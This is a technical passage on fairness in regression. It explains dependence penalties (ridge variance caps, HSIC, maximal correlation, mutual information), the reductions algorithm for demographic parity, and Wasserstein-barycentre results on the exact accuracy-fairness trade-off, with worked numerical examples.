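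The hand-solved university example from the Price of Fairness shows what a given share means. There, the groups' average predictions differed by 0.6 standard deviations, or 6 points if the standard deviation is 10. The group explains 0.09 of the predictions' variance of 0.45, which is a share of 20 per cent. The ridge penalty then gives this curve:

| Cap on the share, r | Gap in average predictions (points) | Excess error | MSE relative to the unconstrained model |
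|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 6.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 4.0 | 0.010 | 1.02 |
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 0.026 | 1.05 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 0.057 | 1.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 1.16 |

The share of variance that the group explains is a squared measure, like the group penalty, so a fifth of the original gap remains when that share is only 1 per cent.

The ridge solution is slightly less accurate than the best model under the cap. At r = 0.10, the optimum has an excess error of 0.009, compared with 0.010 for the ridge solution. The optimum inflates β by 5 per cent, which makes the predictions vary more within each group and so lowers the group's share. The gap in averages is then 4.2 points instead of 4.0. With a single protected attribute, the optimum's excess error is always 1 − r times that of the ridge solution, so the difference is small when the cap is strict. Scutari and colleagues saw the same inflation in a simulation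 and regard it as a drawback, because the coefficients of ordinary features move up and down as r changes.

Scutari and colleagues compared the ridge model with Komiyama's on five datasets, using 50 runs of 10-fold cross-validation. In Communities and Crime, they used the proportions of Black and foreign-born residents directly instead of sorting the communities into groups. The ridge model had a lower test error for every r above zero, though the difference was negligible on Communities and Crime and on German credit data. On four datasets it also had a lower training error for at least some values of r, which should be impossible if Komiyama's method had found its optimum. Scutari and colleagues point out that the protected attributes in those four datasets are almost redundant with one another, which breaks an assumption behind the convex conversion. The ridge model's advantage therefore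 comes largely from numerical problems in solving Komiyama's model.

They also found a flaw in the 2018 experiments, which computed the residuals with a regularised regression. Such residuals are still correlated with the protected attributes, and in a simulation this distorted the measured share by 3 to 5 per cent for strict caps and by up to 16 per cent at r = 0.10.

Scutari's software package *fairml* (2023) implements the ridge method and extends it to other outcomes, such as counts, by replacing variance with deviance, a measure of misfit for those models. Its documentation describes a model with r = 0 as independent of the protected attributes, which is true if predictions and attributes are jointly normal. In the scholarship example, however, the share is zero and the predictions are far from independent. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) applied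 the same cap to an unrecorded attribute that the analyst has to estimate. The cap then guarantees fairness with respect to the estimated groups, which may differ from the real ones.

### Kernel dependence

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two values are. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) takes every pair of people and compares the similarity of their predictions with the similarity of their protected attributes:

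HSIC = (1/n²) Tr(MHLH)

M and L are the tables of similarities between predictions and between attributes, H centres them, and Tr adds up the diagonal. HSIC is positive if people with similar attributes tend to get similar predictions. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, its population value is zero only if the predictions and attributes are independent.

Pérez-Suay, Laparra and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Kernel Learning*, used HSIC as a penalty for regression. For a linear model with centred data, the solution is

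w = (XᵀX + γI + (λ/n²) XᵀAAᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where γ keeps the coefficients small and λ is the fairness weight. The problem is convex, and each λ requires only one matrix inversion. A second version uses kernels for the features and the protected attributes, so it can fit curved relationships, and it also has a direct solution. Both accept several protected attributes, including continuous ones.

Their clearest test on real data used a 1987 survey of 1,473 married women in Indonesia. They predicted whether a woman used contraception, treating the answer as a number during training and converting the prediction to yes or no afterwards. They protected four attributes in turn: the wife's education, the husband's education, the number of children and exposure to the media. In each of 25 repetitions, they trained on 500 women, tuned the settings on another 500 and tested on the remaining 473, using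 25 fairness weights from 10⁻⁷ to 10³. They could reach any level of HSIC by raising the classification error by 2 to 5 per cent. The kernel model did better than the linear one on both error and fairness, and leaving the protected attribute out of the features made the results worse.

The difference was larger in a simulation with a continuous protected attribute and a numerical outcome. The penalised kernel model, which used the attribute as an input, was as fair as an ordinary kernel model without it and had about 30 per cent less error. This is consistent with the university example, where aware predictors also had an advantage.

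The low price of fairness in the survey was obtained with a penalty that controls only the average prediction at each value of the attribute. *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* (Li, Perez-Suay and colleagues, 2019) explains that the direct solution depends on using a linear kernel for the predictions, in which the similarity of two predictions is their product. This kernel limits the penalty to averages. With a Gaussian kernel for age, the penalty would detect the insurer's U-shaped costs, but it is still zero in the scholarship example. Li and colleagues warn that predicted incomes could have the same average for each gender even if the top 10 per cent of earners all had the same gender.

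A Gaussian kernel for the predictions solves this, but the problem is then no longer convex and can't be solved directly. The result also depends heavily on the kernel's width. In the scholarship example, with the groups coded 0 and 1, HSIC is 0.022 if the width is 20 points and nearly 5,000 times smaller if it is 200 points, so the same λ would have a strong effect at the first width and almost none at the second. Li and colleagues propose a normalised version that is less sensitive to these choices.

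### Maximal correlation

Ordinary correlation misses curved relationships because it uses the variables as they are. The maximal correlation, named after Hirschfeld, Gebelein and Rényi, allows any transformation of each:

ρ* = max over g and h of corr(g(f(X)), h(A))

The maximal correlation ρ* runs from 0 to 1. *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that it is zero if and only if the two variables are independent, whether they are continuous or discrete. In the scholarship example, if g is 1 for a prediction of 50 and 0 for any other, it matches group membership perfectly, so ρ* is 1.

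Estimating ρ* from data is difficult. If no two people have exactly the same prediction, some function g always matches the sample's groups perfectly, and the estimate is 1 for any model. Every practical method therefore has to smooth the data or restrict g and h. Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, penalise an upper bound on ρ* instead. A standard bound of this kind is the chi-squared divergence, which compares the joint distribution with what it would be under independence:

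ρ*² ≤ ∫∫ P(f, a)² / [P(f)P(a)] df da − 1

With only two groups, the two sides are equal. The penalty of Mary and colleagues is differentiable and works on small batches of data, so it can be used to train deep neural networks. It can also handle protected attributes such as financial status or mixed ethnicity without first dividing people at a threshold.

Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features*, tried minimizing a neural estimate of the chi-squared bound and minimizing ρ* directly. In the direct version, a second network searches for the transformations g and h with the highest correlation, while the first network learns to predict accurately and keep that correlation low. This optimization problem is not convex, and if the second network fails to find the highest correlation, the first looks fairer than it is. *Rényi Fair Inference*,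 also from 2019, gives an algorithm with convergence guarantees when the protected attribute is binary.

### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much a prediction reduces uncertainty about the person's group:

I(f; A) = average of log [P(A | f) / P(A)]

Dividing the mutual information by the entropy of A, which is the uncertainty about the group before seeing the prediction, gives a number from 0 for independence to 1 for predictions that fully reveal the group. In the scholarship example it is 1, because a prediction of 50 always means group 1.

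Steinberg, Reid and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information*, penalized the mutual information between the prediction f and the group attribute A during training, using a classifier to estimate P(A | f). The classifier has to be refitted whenever the regression model changes, so they chose one with a direct least-squares solution. A gradient-based solver then adjusts the regression model. The combined problem isn't convex, and the method requires a categorical attribute, so age would have to be divided into bands.

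They tested a linear and a quadratic classifier on two datasets, Communities and Crime and a sample of 5,000 law students whose grade average the model predicted. The quadratic classifier gave the best trade-offs on the crime data. The linear one failed there but mostly worked for the law students. The scholarship example shows how a linear classifier can fail. One group's predictions are all 50 and the other's are 30 or 70. No single cutoff separates the groups, so a linear classifier gives everyone a probability of one half of being in either group, and the estimated mutual information is zero. A quadratic classifier can identify both groups perfectly by using the squared distance from 50.

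The group penalty of Berk and colleagues did about as well as the quadratic version at some settings but never reached full independence. Its computing time also grew with the square of the number of people, while the classifier method's grew linearly. Scutari and colleagues later reported that their ridge model had a lower error than this method on three datasets when the permitted share of explained variance was below 10 per cent. But they compared the models at equal values of that share, which the ridge penalty controls directly and mutual information doesn't.

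| Penalty | Value in the scholarship example | Convex for a linear model? | Continuous attribute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference in averages | 0 | yes | no |
| Squared covariance | 0 | yes | yes, linear trends only |
| Share of explained variance | 0 | no, but ridge version is | yes, linear trends only |
| HSIC, linear kernel for predictions | 0 | yes | yes, averages only |
| HSIC, Gaussian kernels | 0.022 at width 20 | no | yes |
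| Maximal correlation | 1 | no | yes |
| Normalised mutual information | 1 | no | not in this version |

None of these values converts directly into squared error. In *A Minimax Framework for Quantifying Risk-Fairness Trade-Off in Regression*, Chzhen and Schreuder (2020) chose a Wasserstein distance partly because it does.

### Fairness given the true outcome

The same formula, with one more classifier, gives the measure of fairness conditional on the true outcome that Steinberg and colleagues proposed. They compare a classifier that uses only the recorded outcome y with one that also uses the prediction f, and average the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

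I(f; A | Y) ≈ (1/n) Σ log [ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ, fᵢ) / ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ)]

Here ρ is the probability that a classifier gives to the person's actual group. Suppose a man earned a grade of 72 and the model predicted 78. If the first classifier gives a probability of 0.50 that he is a man and the second gives 0.75, his term in the sum is log(0.75/0.50) = log(1.5), or about 0.41. If the prediction adds no information about his group beyond what the grade provides, his term is zero. Dividing by the uncertainty about the group that remains once y is known puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

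In one of their simulations, recorded outcomes differed between the groups but predictions did not. The unconditional measure was about zero, so the model satisfied demographic parity, but the conditional measure was 0.84. The model underpredicted one group relative to the other at every level of true outcome.

Weak classifiers can make unfair predictions look fair, and so can a poor choice of average. Steinberg and colleagues also tried averaging the ratio of the two groups' probabilities without taking logarithms, but this was less reliable. One person with a probability close to zero can dominate that average, and unfairness towards one group can cancel unfairness towards the other. On the crime data, this average reached its ideal value while the predictions were still clearly unfair.

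In the same experiment, as Steinberg and colleagues raised the weight on Berk's group penalty, predictions depended less on race among communities with the same crime rate. But actual crime rates began to differ by race among communities with the same prediction. Someone who used the predictions would make systematic errors in opposite directions for the two groups.

### What a penalised model estimates

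The error measure determines what a model estimates. Minimising squared error gives the average outcome for people with the same features, and minimising absolute error gives the median. The study of this link is called property elicitation. Finocchiaro (2023), in *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers*, asks when adding a fairness penalty changes the quantity a model estimates.

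Her theorem covers problems with a finite number of possible decisions. Under mild conditions, adding the penalty leaves the estimated quantity unchanged for every distribution of outcomes only if the decisions that minimise the error also minimise the penalty on its own. The one exception is a penalty that never favours one decision over another.

Suppose two applicants from different groups have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.55 of passing a course. A model that minimises the expected error rate rejects the first and admits the second. Suppose the model instead minimises a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.9 on the expected error rate and 0.1 on the difference between the groups' admission rates. Rejecting both applicants then scores 0.43, admitting both scores 0.47, and admitting only the second scores 0.48. The model therefore rejects both, although the second is more likely than not to pass.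 If the probabilities were 0.20 and 0.90, the penalty would not change the decisions, because the added errors from treating the applicants alike would outweigh it.

A penalty version of bounded group loss passes Finocchiaro's test because it only gives some groups' errors more weight, which leaves the best decision for each person unchanged. The weights still matter in practice because real models are too limited to make the best decision for everyone, so fitting them means favouring some people's accuracy over others'.

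The same reasoning applies to the dependence penalties in regression. When the groups' true averages differ, the best predictor m(x) does not minimise any of these penalties, so a penalised model no longer estimates the average outcome. In the university example, the aware model that closes the 6-point gap predicts 3 points too low for one group and 3 too high for the other. Students in the first group with a predicted grade of 69 would average 72, which an admissions officer who reads the prediction as a forecast needs to know.

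Whether a penalty changes decisions depends on the data. In the German lending data that Finocchiaro used, 73 per cent of applicants aged 25 or over and 58 per cent of younger ones had the favourable outcome. Both rates are above one half, so the average member of either group would get a loan with or without a penalty, and no fairness weight made a significant difference. In a heart disease dataset, the rates were on opposite sides of one half, at 75 per cent for one sex and 45 per cent for the other. There the parity penalty narrowed the difference, and accuracy tended to fall once the penalty's weight exceeded 0.3.

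## Enforcing parity at every threshold with ordinary learning algorithms

Penalties that detect every departure from parity are usually not convex, so in 2019 Agarwal and colleagues instead capped the difference between the distributions directly. They met the cap by retraining an ordinary learning algorithm many times on altered data. Computer scientists call this a reduction because it turns a new problem into a series of problems that existing software can solve. The method works with linear models, tree ensembles and most other models that accept weighted training data.

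### The cap

Outcomes and predictions have to lie between 0 and 1, so a grade of 70 becomes 0.70. For each group a and threshold z, let

γ(a, z) = P[f(X) ≥ z | A = a] − P[f(X) ≥ z].

This is the share of the group with a prediction of at least z, minus the same share for everyone. The training problem is then

minimise the expected loss subject to |γ(a, z)| ≤ ε for every group a and every z from 0 to 1.

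The cap compares each group with the whole population, so the KS gap it allows depends on the sizes of the groups. If half of the university's applicants are women, the women's share differs from the overall share by half the difference between women and men, and a cap of 0.05 allows a KS gap of 0.10. If only a tenth are women, their share differs from the overall share by nine-tenths of that difference, and the same cap allows a KS gap of about 0.056. The designer can also set a different ε for each group.

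Like parity, the cap imposes infinitely many constraints, one for each z. In a finite sample, only the thresholds equal to someone's prediction matter, but these change with the model, so nobody can list them before training.

### One prediction as forty yes/no decisions

Agarwal and colleagues reduce the infinitely many thresholds to a finite number by rounding the predictions. They divide the scale into N equal steps and round each prediction down to the start of its step. With N = 40, a step is 2.5 points on the university's scale, so 66 becomes 65. The share of rounded predictions that reach 66 then equals the share that reach 67.5, and a model that meets the cap at the 40 grid values meets it at every threshold. If the loss is measured from the middle of each step, rounding adds roughly 0.5 to the MSE, which is small compared with the MSE of 60 in the earlier example.

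A rounded prediction is equivalent to a series of yes/no decisions about whether the applicant clears each threshold. The loss can be split up in the same way:

loss = loss in the lowest step + (1/N) Σ c(y, z) × [1 if f(x) ≥ z, otherwise 0]

Here c(y, z) is N times the change in loss when the prediction moves up past z. Agarwal and colleagues use half the squared error as the loss, so c(y, z) simplifies to z − y at every threshold below the top of the scale. Clearing a threshold therefore reduces the loss if the threshold is below the student's true grade and increases it if the threshold is above. For a student with a grade of 70 and a coarse grid of four steps, the sums are as follows.

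| Highest threshold cleared | Cost of clearing it, z − y | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| none | | 0.165 |
| 25 | −0.45 | 0.053 |
| 50 | −0.20 | 0.003 |
| 75 | +0.05 | 0.015 |

The loss is lowest when the prediction clears 50 but not 75, which is the step that contains 70.

Solving 40 fair classification problems separately could give contradictory answers, with an applicant clearing the threshold of 70 in one and failing the threshold of 65 in another. For unaware predictors, Divol and Gaucher (2024) prove in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* that thresholding the best fair regression function gives the best fair classifiers exactly when the classifiers' decision sets are nested. Nested means that whoever passes a stricter classifier also passes the laxer ones. The reduction takes all 40 decisions from one prediction, so within each model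 they are always nested.

### A multiplier for every constraint

With two groups and 40 thresholds there are 80 values of γ. Each must be at most ε and at least −ε, which gives 160 one-sided constraints. The method attaches a multiplier to each one, in place of the single fairness weight λ of a penalty method:

L = average cost + Σ [λ⁺(a, z)(γ(a, z) − ε) + λ⁻(a, z)(−γ(a, z) − ε)]

The sum runs over all groups and thresholds. No multiplier can be negative, and together they can't exceed a bound B. This expression is the Lagrangian of the problem. Agarwal and colleagues treat it as a game in which one player chooses models to make L small and the other chooses multipliers to make it large. They solve it with an algorithm that Agarwal and four other colleagues had published for yes/no decisions in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018):

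1. Give all 160 multipliers the same value. The two directions cancel, so the first model is the ordinary unconstrained one.
2. Measure γ for each group and threshold.
3. Multiply each multiplier by exp(η × violation), where η is a small learning rate and the violation is γ − ε or −γ − ε, then rescale them to respect B. The multipliers of violated constraints grow relative to the others.
4. Retrain the model with the new multipliers.
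5. Average the models and the multipliers over all rounds. Stop when neither player could improve L by more than a tolerance ν, and otherwise return to step 2.

The retraining in step 4 needs no special fairness software, because the multipliers only change the cost of clearing each threshold:

new cost = (z − y) + Nλ(a, z)/p(a) − N Σ λ(b, z)

Here λ is λ⁺ − λ⁻, p(a) is group a's share of the population and the sum runs over all groups b. Suppose that half of the applicants are men and that too many men and too few women have predictions of at least 70. If Nλ at this threshold has reached 0.05 for men and −0.05 for women, the sum over groups is zero, and dividing by one half adds 0.10 to the cost for men and subtracts 0.10 for women. For a man with a grade of 75, the cost of a prediction of at least 70 rises from −0.05 to +0.05, so training now favours a prediction below 70. For a woman with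 a grade of 65, the cost falls from +0.05 to −0.05, so training now favours a prediction of at least 70. The protected attribute changes the costs in training, but the finished model needs it only if the designer included it among the features.

Exact retraining treats every pair of a person and a threshold as a case for a classifier. The case is labeled "clears" if its cost is negative and "does not clear" if its cost is positive, and its weight is the size of the cost. With 40 thresholds, a thousand students become 40,000 weighted cases.

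### The least-squares shortcut

To avoid this expansion, Agarwal and colleagues add up each person's costs in advance and use the prediction with the lowest total as that person's new target. They then fit an ordinary regression to the new targets, so a thousand students remain a thousand cases. In the example, the man's target falls from 75 to 67.5 and the woman's rises from 65 to 70.

The shortcut is a heuristic because it keeps only the prediction that gives each person the lowest total and discards the totals for nearby predictions. For the woman, moving from 65 to 67.5 clears a threshold, which adds 0.025 to her total and earns no discount, so 67.5 is worse than 65. The discount makes up for the extra error only at 70. Least squares still treats 67.5 as an improvement because it is closer to the target of 70. If the model can't reach 70 for her, the shortcut can add error without any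 gain in parity.

Retraining a linear model once on a sample of 1,000 law students took 3.5 seconds with least squares, compared with 18.9 seconds with the classification method. A related shortcut for logistic regression took 3.6 seconds. It replaces each person with two weighted copies, one labelled 0 and one labelled 1.

### Why the result is a mixture

The averaging in step 5 is needed because the model from any single round may exceed the cap. When the surcharge on men at 70 is high, the next model may put too few men above 70. The surcharge then falls, and a later model puts too many there again. The average over the rounds can meet the cap even if every individual model exceeds it.

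The method therefore returns a list of models with a probability for each, and it makes each prediction with a model drawn at random using these probabilities. The mixture's expected loss and expected γ are the weighted averages of the models' values. This extends the earlier coin flip between the university's models A and E to a longer list of models.

Replacing the lottery with the average of the models' predictions never raises the expected squared error, but it can break parity. Suppose one model predicts 50 for every woman and another predicts 70 for every woman, while both predict 50 for the same half of the men and 70 for the other half. A fair coin flip between the models gives each group an even split between 50 and 70. Averaging gives every woman 60 and leaves the men at 50 and 70, so the KS gap is 0.5.

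### What the guarantees cover

If every retraining finds the true minimum, the final mixture has a training loss at most 2ν above that of any mixture that meets the cap, and it exceeds the cap by at most (2 + 2ν)/B. The algorithm needs no more than

16B² log(2 × groups × N + 1)/ν²

rounds to get there. This worst case is enormous. With two groups and N = 40, getting within 0.01 of the cap and within 0.02 of the best loss could take 33 billion rounds. Actual runs are far shorter. Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk (2024), in *Fair and Accurate Regression*, ran the method on two datasets of about 2,000 cases and needed between one and seven minutes for each cap. Fairlearn, a Python package for fair machine learning, stops its version of the algorithm after 50 rounds by default.

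A second theorem covers new data from the same population. For simple model classes, the excess loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, and the excess over the cap shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of each group's size. The possible excess over the cap is therefore about ten times as large for a group of 100 people as for a group of 10,000, so the guarantee is weakest for small minorities. The grid also has to become finer as the sample grows. At N = 40, the theoretical bound on the loss added by rounding alone is 0.025, which is equivalent to an MSE of 500 on the university's scale and about a thousand times the realistic figure. The theorem shows that the method converges on the right answer, but it is little help in estimating the error on any particular dataset.

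Both results compare the mixture only with other mixtures of the same kind of model, such as linear ones. They also assume exact retraining, which the least-squares shortcut doesn't provide. Even the classification method doesn't retrain linear models exactly, because minimising the number of misclassified cases is computationally hard. Agarwal and colleagues minimised a convex substitute, the hinge loss, in their experiments.

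### Experiments on three datasets

They tested the reduction on the Adult, Law School, and Communities and Crime datasets. Berk and colleagues had used all three, but here the Law School outcome is a student's grade average instead of the bar exam result, so two of the three outcomes are numerical.

| Dataset | Cases | Prediction | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | probability of earning over $50,000 | gender |
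| Law School | 20,649 | grade average | race, white or non-white |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | violent crime rate | race, majority white or not |

They also drew a random sample of 2,000 cases from each of the two larger datasets, to see how the method works with less data. They used half of each of the five resulting datasets for training and half for testing. They trained one mixture for each of a range of caps, with N = 40 throughout, and kept the mixtures on the Pareto frontier of the training data. They plotted the loss and the largest violation of these mixtures on the test data. Choosing the frontier on the test data would have favoured mixtures that did well there by chance.

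The reduction cut the disparity substantially on Adult and Law School with little increase in loss, but the loss rose more on Communities and Crime. Agarwal and colleagues suggest treating a steep curve like this as a reason to check the quality of the data on the two groups, and add that in some settings it may be best to avoid a technological fix altogether.

For the two numerical outcomes, they compared the reduction with a linear model that Johnson, Foster and Stine proposed in 2016. That model has the lowest squared error among linear models whose predictions have zero correlation with the protected attribute. The reduction gave better trade-offs on both outcomes, and on the Law School training data the zero-correlation model wasn't on the frontier. One would expect this when unfairness is measured by the largest gap at any threshold, since zero correlation only equalises the averages.

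The result on Adult is more surprising. The 2018 classification method, which enforces parity at a single cut-off, did slightly better than the reduction, even though the test measured disparity at every threshold, as the reduction was designed to handle. The difference was statistically significant on the full Adult data but not on the sample of 2,000. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this result to the shortcuts they used on Adult, having run the exact classification approach only on the three small datasets. The shortcut based on logistic loss also did better on Adult than the one based on least squares, probably because logistic loss was the measure of error. On most of the datasets that allowed a comparison, the shortcuts did about as well as the slower exact approach.

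### Identical applicants, different predictions

A mixture can give identical applicants different predictions, so Little and colleagues' concern about transparency also applies to it, and Deza and colleagues share that concern. They found that the mixtures consisted mainly of accurate but less fair models with high probabilities and fair but inaccurate models with low probabilities. A few applicants, chosen at random, therefore get much worse forecasts than the rest, and those forecasts account for part of the mixture's measured fairness.

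If the university draws one model for the whole year, it treats identical applicants alike, but the cap holds only on average over many years. With an even mixture of A and E, it would use A in about half of the years, and the KS gap in those years would be 0.40. Drawing separately for each applicant brings the gap within one year close to the promised 0.20, but identical applicants can then be treated differently. Fairlearn draws separately for each person. Fixing the random seed makes the results reproducible, but two identical applicants on the same list can still get different predictions.

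Fairlearn's *Mitigation* guide responds that many definitions of fairness can't be satisfied without randomisation, and that the package gives users the exact probabilities. Tang and Zhang's result on equalized odds supports the first claim for some definitions. The defence is weaker for demographic parity in regression, because a constant prediction satisfies it without randomisation. Here randomisation is used to lower the error at a given cap, and a university could reasonably decide that the gain isn't worth it. An auditor with the list of models and probabilities can at least calculate how far any applicant's prediction might have varied.

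### Faster training without randomisation

Deza and colleagues look for a single linear model that meets the cap. They introduce a variable for every person and threshold, equal to 1 if the person's prediction clears the threshold and 0 otherwise. Finding the best model is NP-hard even with one threshold, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large problem of this kind in reasonable time. Their exact solver often reached its one-hour limit on artificial datasets of at most 100 cases.

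The usual remedy is a relaxation, which lets the variables take any value between 0 and 1. A simple relaxation fails here because setting every variable to one half makes the groups look equal at every threshold, whatever the model predicts, so the solver returns the unconstrained model. Deza and colleagues therefore tie each person's variables to the error of that person's prediction, which rules out many of these false solutions and keeps the problem convex. A single solver run then replaces the long series of retrainings. The table gives average training times in seconds over 13 caps.

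| Dataset | Reduction | Relaxation | Relaxation, then coordinate descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 191 | 4.9 | not reported |
| Law School, 2,000 cases | 136 | 3.9 | 45 |
| Law School, all cases | 1,417 | 56 | 628 |

The relaxation was on average 33 times faster than the reduction for linear regression, and about twice as fast for logistic regression on Adult. Its trade-offs between error and parity were at least competitive, with the largest gains on Communities and Crime. On Law School, though, tightening the cap beyond a certain point made the model no fairer. Coordinate descent, which adjusts one coefficient at a time, produced fairer models but lost much of the speed advantage. The relaxation also applies only to linear and generalised linear models, whereas the reduction can train tree ensembles.

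### Support in current software

The main packages don't include a ready-made version of the parity reduction for numerical outcomes. Fairlearn's version of the algorithm accepts numerical outcomes, but its 2021 guide lists bounded group loss as the only constraint for regression. The guide defines demographic parity for yes/no classifiers, comparing one selection rate per group. The draft change list in Fairlearn v0.13.0, released in October 2025, adds no other constraint for regression. For parity with numerical outcomes, Fairlearn instead offers a neural network trained against a second network, which is trained to infer the protected attribute, but this approach lacks the reduction's guarantees.

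Other packages have the same gap. The version of the algorithm in AIF360, a fairness toolkit from IBM, takes labels of 0 or 1. The regression example in Holistic AI's *Bias Mitigation with Grid Search Reduction* uses bounded group loss on the Communities and Crime data. Agarwal and colleagues have published code for the parity version on GitHub.

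## The exact curve under demographic parity

The curves that Berk, Agarwal and their colleagues measured depend on the training method, and a better method could lower them. For aware predictors and squared error, the lowest possible curve under demographic parity has an exact formula. *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet, 2020) and *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) independently found the end of the curve where parity is exact. Chzhen and Schreuder then derived the rest.

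### The error that exact parity adds

Suppose a company predicts salaries, in thousands of euros, for two groups of equal size. The best possible predictor, m, takes the group as an input. Its predictions are normally distributed in each group, with a mean of 45 in group A and 55 in group B, and a standard deviation of 8 in both. The noise has a variance of 75, so m has an MSE of 75.

The excess error of a fair predictor is the average squared change from m's predictions to the new ones. To achieve exact parity with the least excess error, the company therefore needs to move both groups' predictions to the common distribution that requires the smallest average squared change.

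The cheapest way to turn one distribution into another is to keep everyone in order. If predictions of 40 and 50 have to become 45 and 55, moving each up by 5 gives squared changes of 25 and 25. Swapping the order gives 225 and 25. The root mean squared change under the cheapest matching is the Wasserstein-2 distance, W₂. Let Q(u) be the quantile function, which gives the prediction at rank u, so that Q(0.5) is the median. Then

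W₂²(ν₁, ν₂) = ∫₀¹ (Q₁(u) − Q₂(u))² du,

where ν₁ and ν₂ are the two distributions.

The best common distribution is the barycentre, ν̄. At every rank it has the weighted average of the groups' predictions, because a weighted average minimises a weighted sum of squared distances:

Q̄(u) = Σ pₛ Qₛ(u)

Here pₛ is group s's share of the population. The theorem of 2020 is that

lowest excess error under exact parity = Σ pₛ W₂²(νₛ, ν̄) = U(m).

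Chzhen and Schreuder measure any predictor's unfairness by U, which is zero only under exact parity. With two groups, U simplifies to p₁p₂W₂²(ν₁, ν₂). In the salary example, the groups differ by 10 at every rank, so U is 0.25 × 100 = 25, and exact parity raises the MSE from 75 to 100.

The proof by Le Gouic and colleagues is short. Any fair predictor transforms each group's old distribution of predictions into the new one, so its average squared change is at least the minimum needed for that transformation. If no noticeable fraction of a group shares a single prediction, a fixed rule can achieve this minimum.

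Their argument applies to every fairness condition that depends only on the groups' distributions of predictions. For example, shifting each group's predictions by a constant is enough to equalize their averages, and the resulting excess error is p₁p₂ times the squared difference in averages. In the salary example this is 25, the same as under full parity, because the groups differ only in their averages. If group B had a standard deviation of 12 instead of 8, equal averages would still add 25, but full parity would add 0.25 × (10² + 4²) = 29.

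### One applicant's prediction

The best fair predictor finds a person's rank within their own group, looks up the prediction at that rank in every group, and averages the results:

g(x, s) = Σ pₜ Qₜ(Fₛ(m(x, s)))

The sum runs over all groups t, and Fₛ gives the share of group s with a prediction at or below a given value.

Anna is an applicant in group A with a predicted salary of 49. About 69 per cent of her group have a prediction at or below hers. Ben, who has the same rank in group B, has a prediction of 59. Their fair prediction is 0.5 × 49 + 0.5 × 59 = 54. Every prediction in group A rises by 5, and every prediction in group B falls by 5.

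The fair predictor never reverses the order of two people in the same group, because a higher original prediction means a higher rank and a higher rank never means a lower fair prediction. The fair predictor is also far from constant. Parity always removes exactly U from the variance of m's predictions, which falls here from 89 to 64. The share of the variance in salaries that the model explains falls from 54 to 39 per cent.

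### Post-processing without new labels

Only m has to be learned from recorded salaries. The ranks, quantiles and group shares require nothing but people's features and groups, which are usually easier to collect. Chzhen and colleagues turn this into a post-processing algorithm:

1. Train an ordinary model that takes the group as an input.
2. Collect files on more people from each group, with or without recorded salaries. Split each group's files into two halves, compute the model's predictions, and add a tiny random number to each one to break ties.
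3. Sort the predictions in every half.
4. For a new applicant, compute the prediction, add a tiny random number and find its rank in the second half of the applicant's own group. Look up the value at that rank in the first half of every group, and average these values using the group shares as weights.

The company sorts the predictions once and then needs only a quick search through a sorted list for each new applicant. It doesn't have to tune a fairness weight or retrain a model.

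The fairness guarantee holds for any trained model and any population. If the smaller group has N extra files, the expected KS gap is at most 6/√(N + 1). This bound is 0.06 for 10,000 files and 0.60 for 100, and lowering it to 0.05 takes about 14,400 files. Gaps in benchmark tests were usually much smaller than the bound. Accuracy has no such guarantee. If the trained model estimates m poorly, the algorithm's predictions will still be nearly fair but can be far from the best fair ones.

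Chzhen and colleagues suggest random numbers of about 0.00001, but even numbers this small matter when a model gives many people the same prediction, as a small decision tree does. In the earlier scholarship example, everyone in group 1 had a prediction of 50, and group 2 was split evenly between 30 and 70. The random numbers put group 1 in a random order. The lower half is then matched with 30 and receives 40, and the upper half is matched with 70 and receives 60.

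This lottery has an excess error of 100. If the applicants in group 1 have identical files, a rule without randomness must give them all the same number, so under parity everyone must get that number. The best choice is 50, with an excess error of 200. Le Gouic and colleagues therefore allow the optimal predictor to randomise when there are ties, and the objection that identical applicants get different predictions applies here too.

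### The square-root law

A company that finds exact parity too expensive can cap U at a fraction α of its original value. Chzhen and Schreuder prove that the best predictor under this cap is a mixture of the original and the fair prediction:

f_α(x, s) = √α m(x, s) + (1 − √α) g(x, s)

Its unfairness is αU(m), and its excess error is (1 − √α)²U(m). At α = 1/4, Anna's prediction is 51.5, halfway between 49 and 54.

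Since the unconstrained model's MSE is the noise variance σ², the Price of Fairness is

PoF(α) = 1 + (1 − √α)² U(m)/σ²

The table shows the salary example. The values of λ are the fairness weights that lead to the same predictors.

| α | λ | Gap in averages | KS gap | Excess error | PoF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.47 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.41 | 7.1 | 0.34 | 2.1 | 1.03 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 5 | 0.25 | 6.25 | 1.08 |
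| 1/10 | 2.16 | 3.2 | 0.16 | 11.7 | 1.16 |
| 1/100 | 9 | 1 | 0.05 | 20.25 | 1.27 |
| 0 | no finite value | 0 | 0 | 25 | 1.33 |

Halving the unfairness of the original predictor m adds only about 8.6 per cent of the error that exact parity adds (Chzhen and Schreuder give 8.5). They correctly compare the resulting predictor with m in their derivation, but in their introductory summary they call it twice as fair as the exactly fair predictor, which is impossible because the exactly fair predictor has no unfairness.

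At the other end of the curve, removing the last 1 per cent of U adds 4.75 to the MSE, more than twice as much as removing the first half. An organisation that accepts an average difference of 1,000 euros avoids almost a fifth of the full increase in error.

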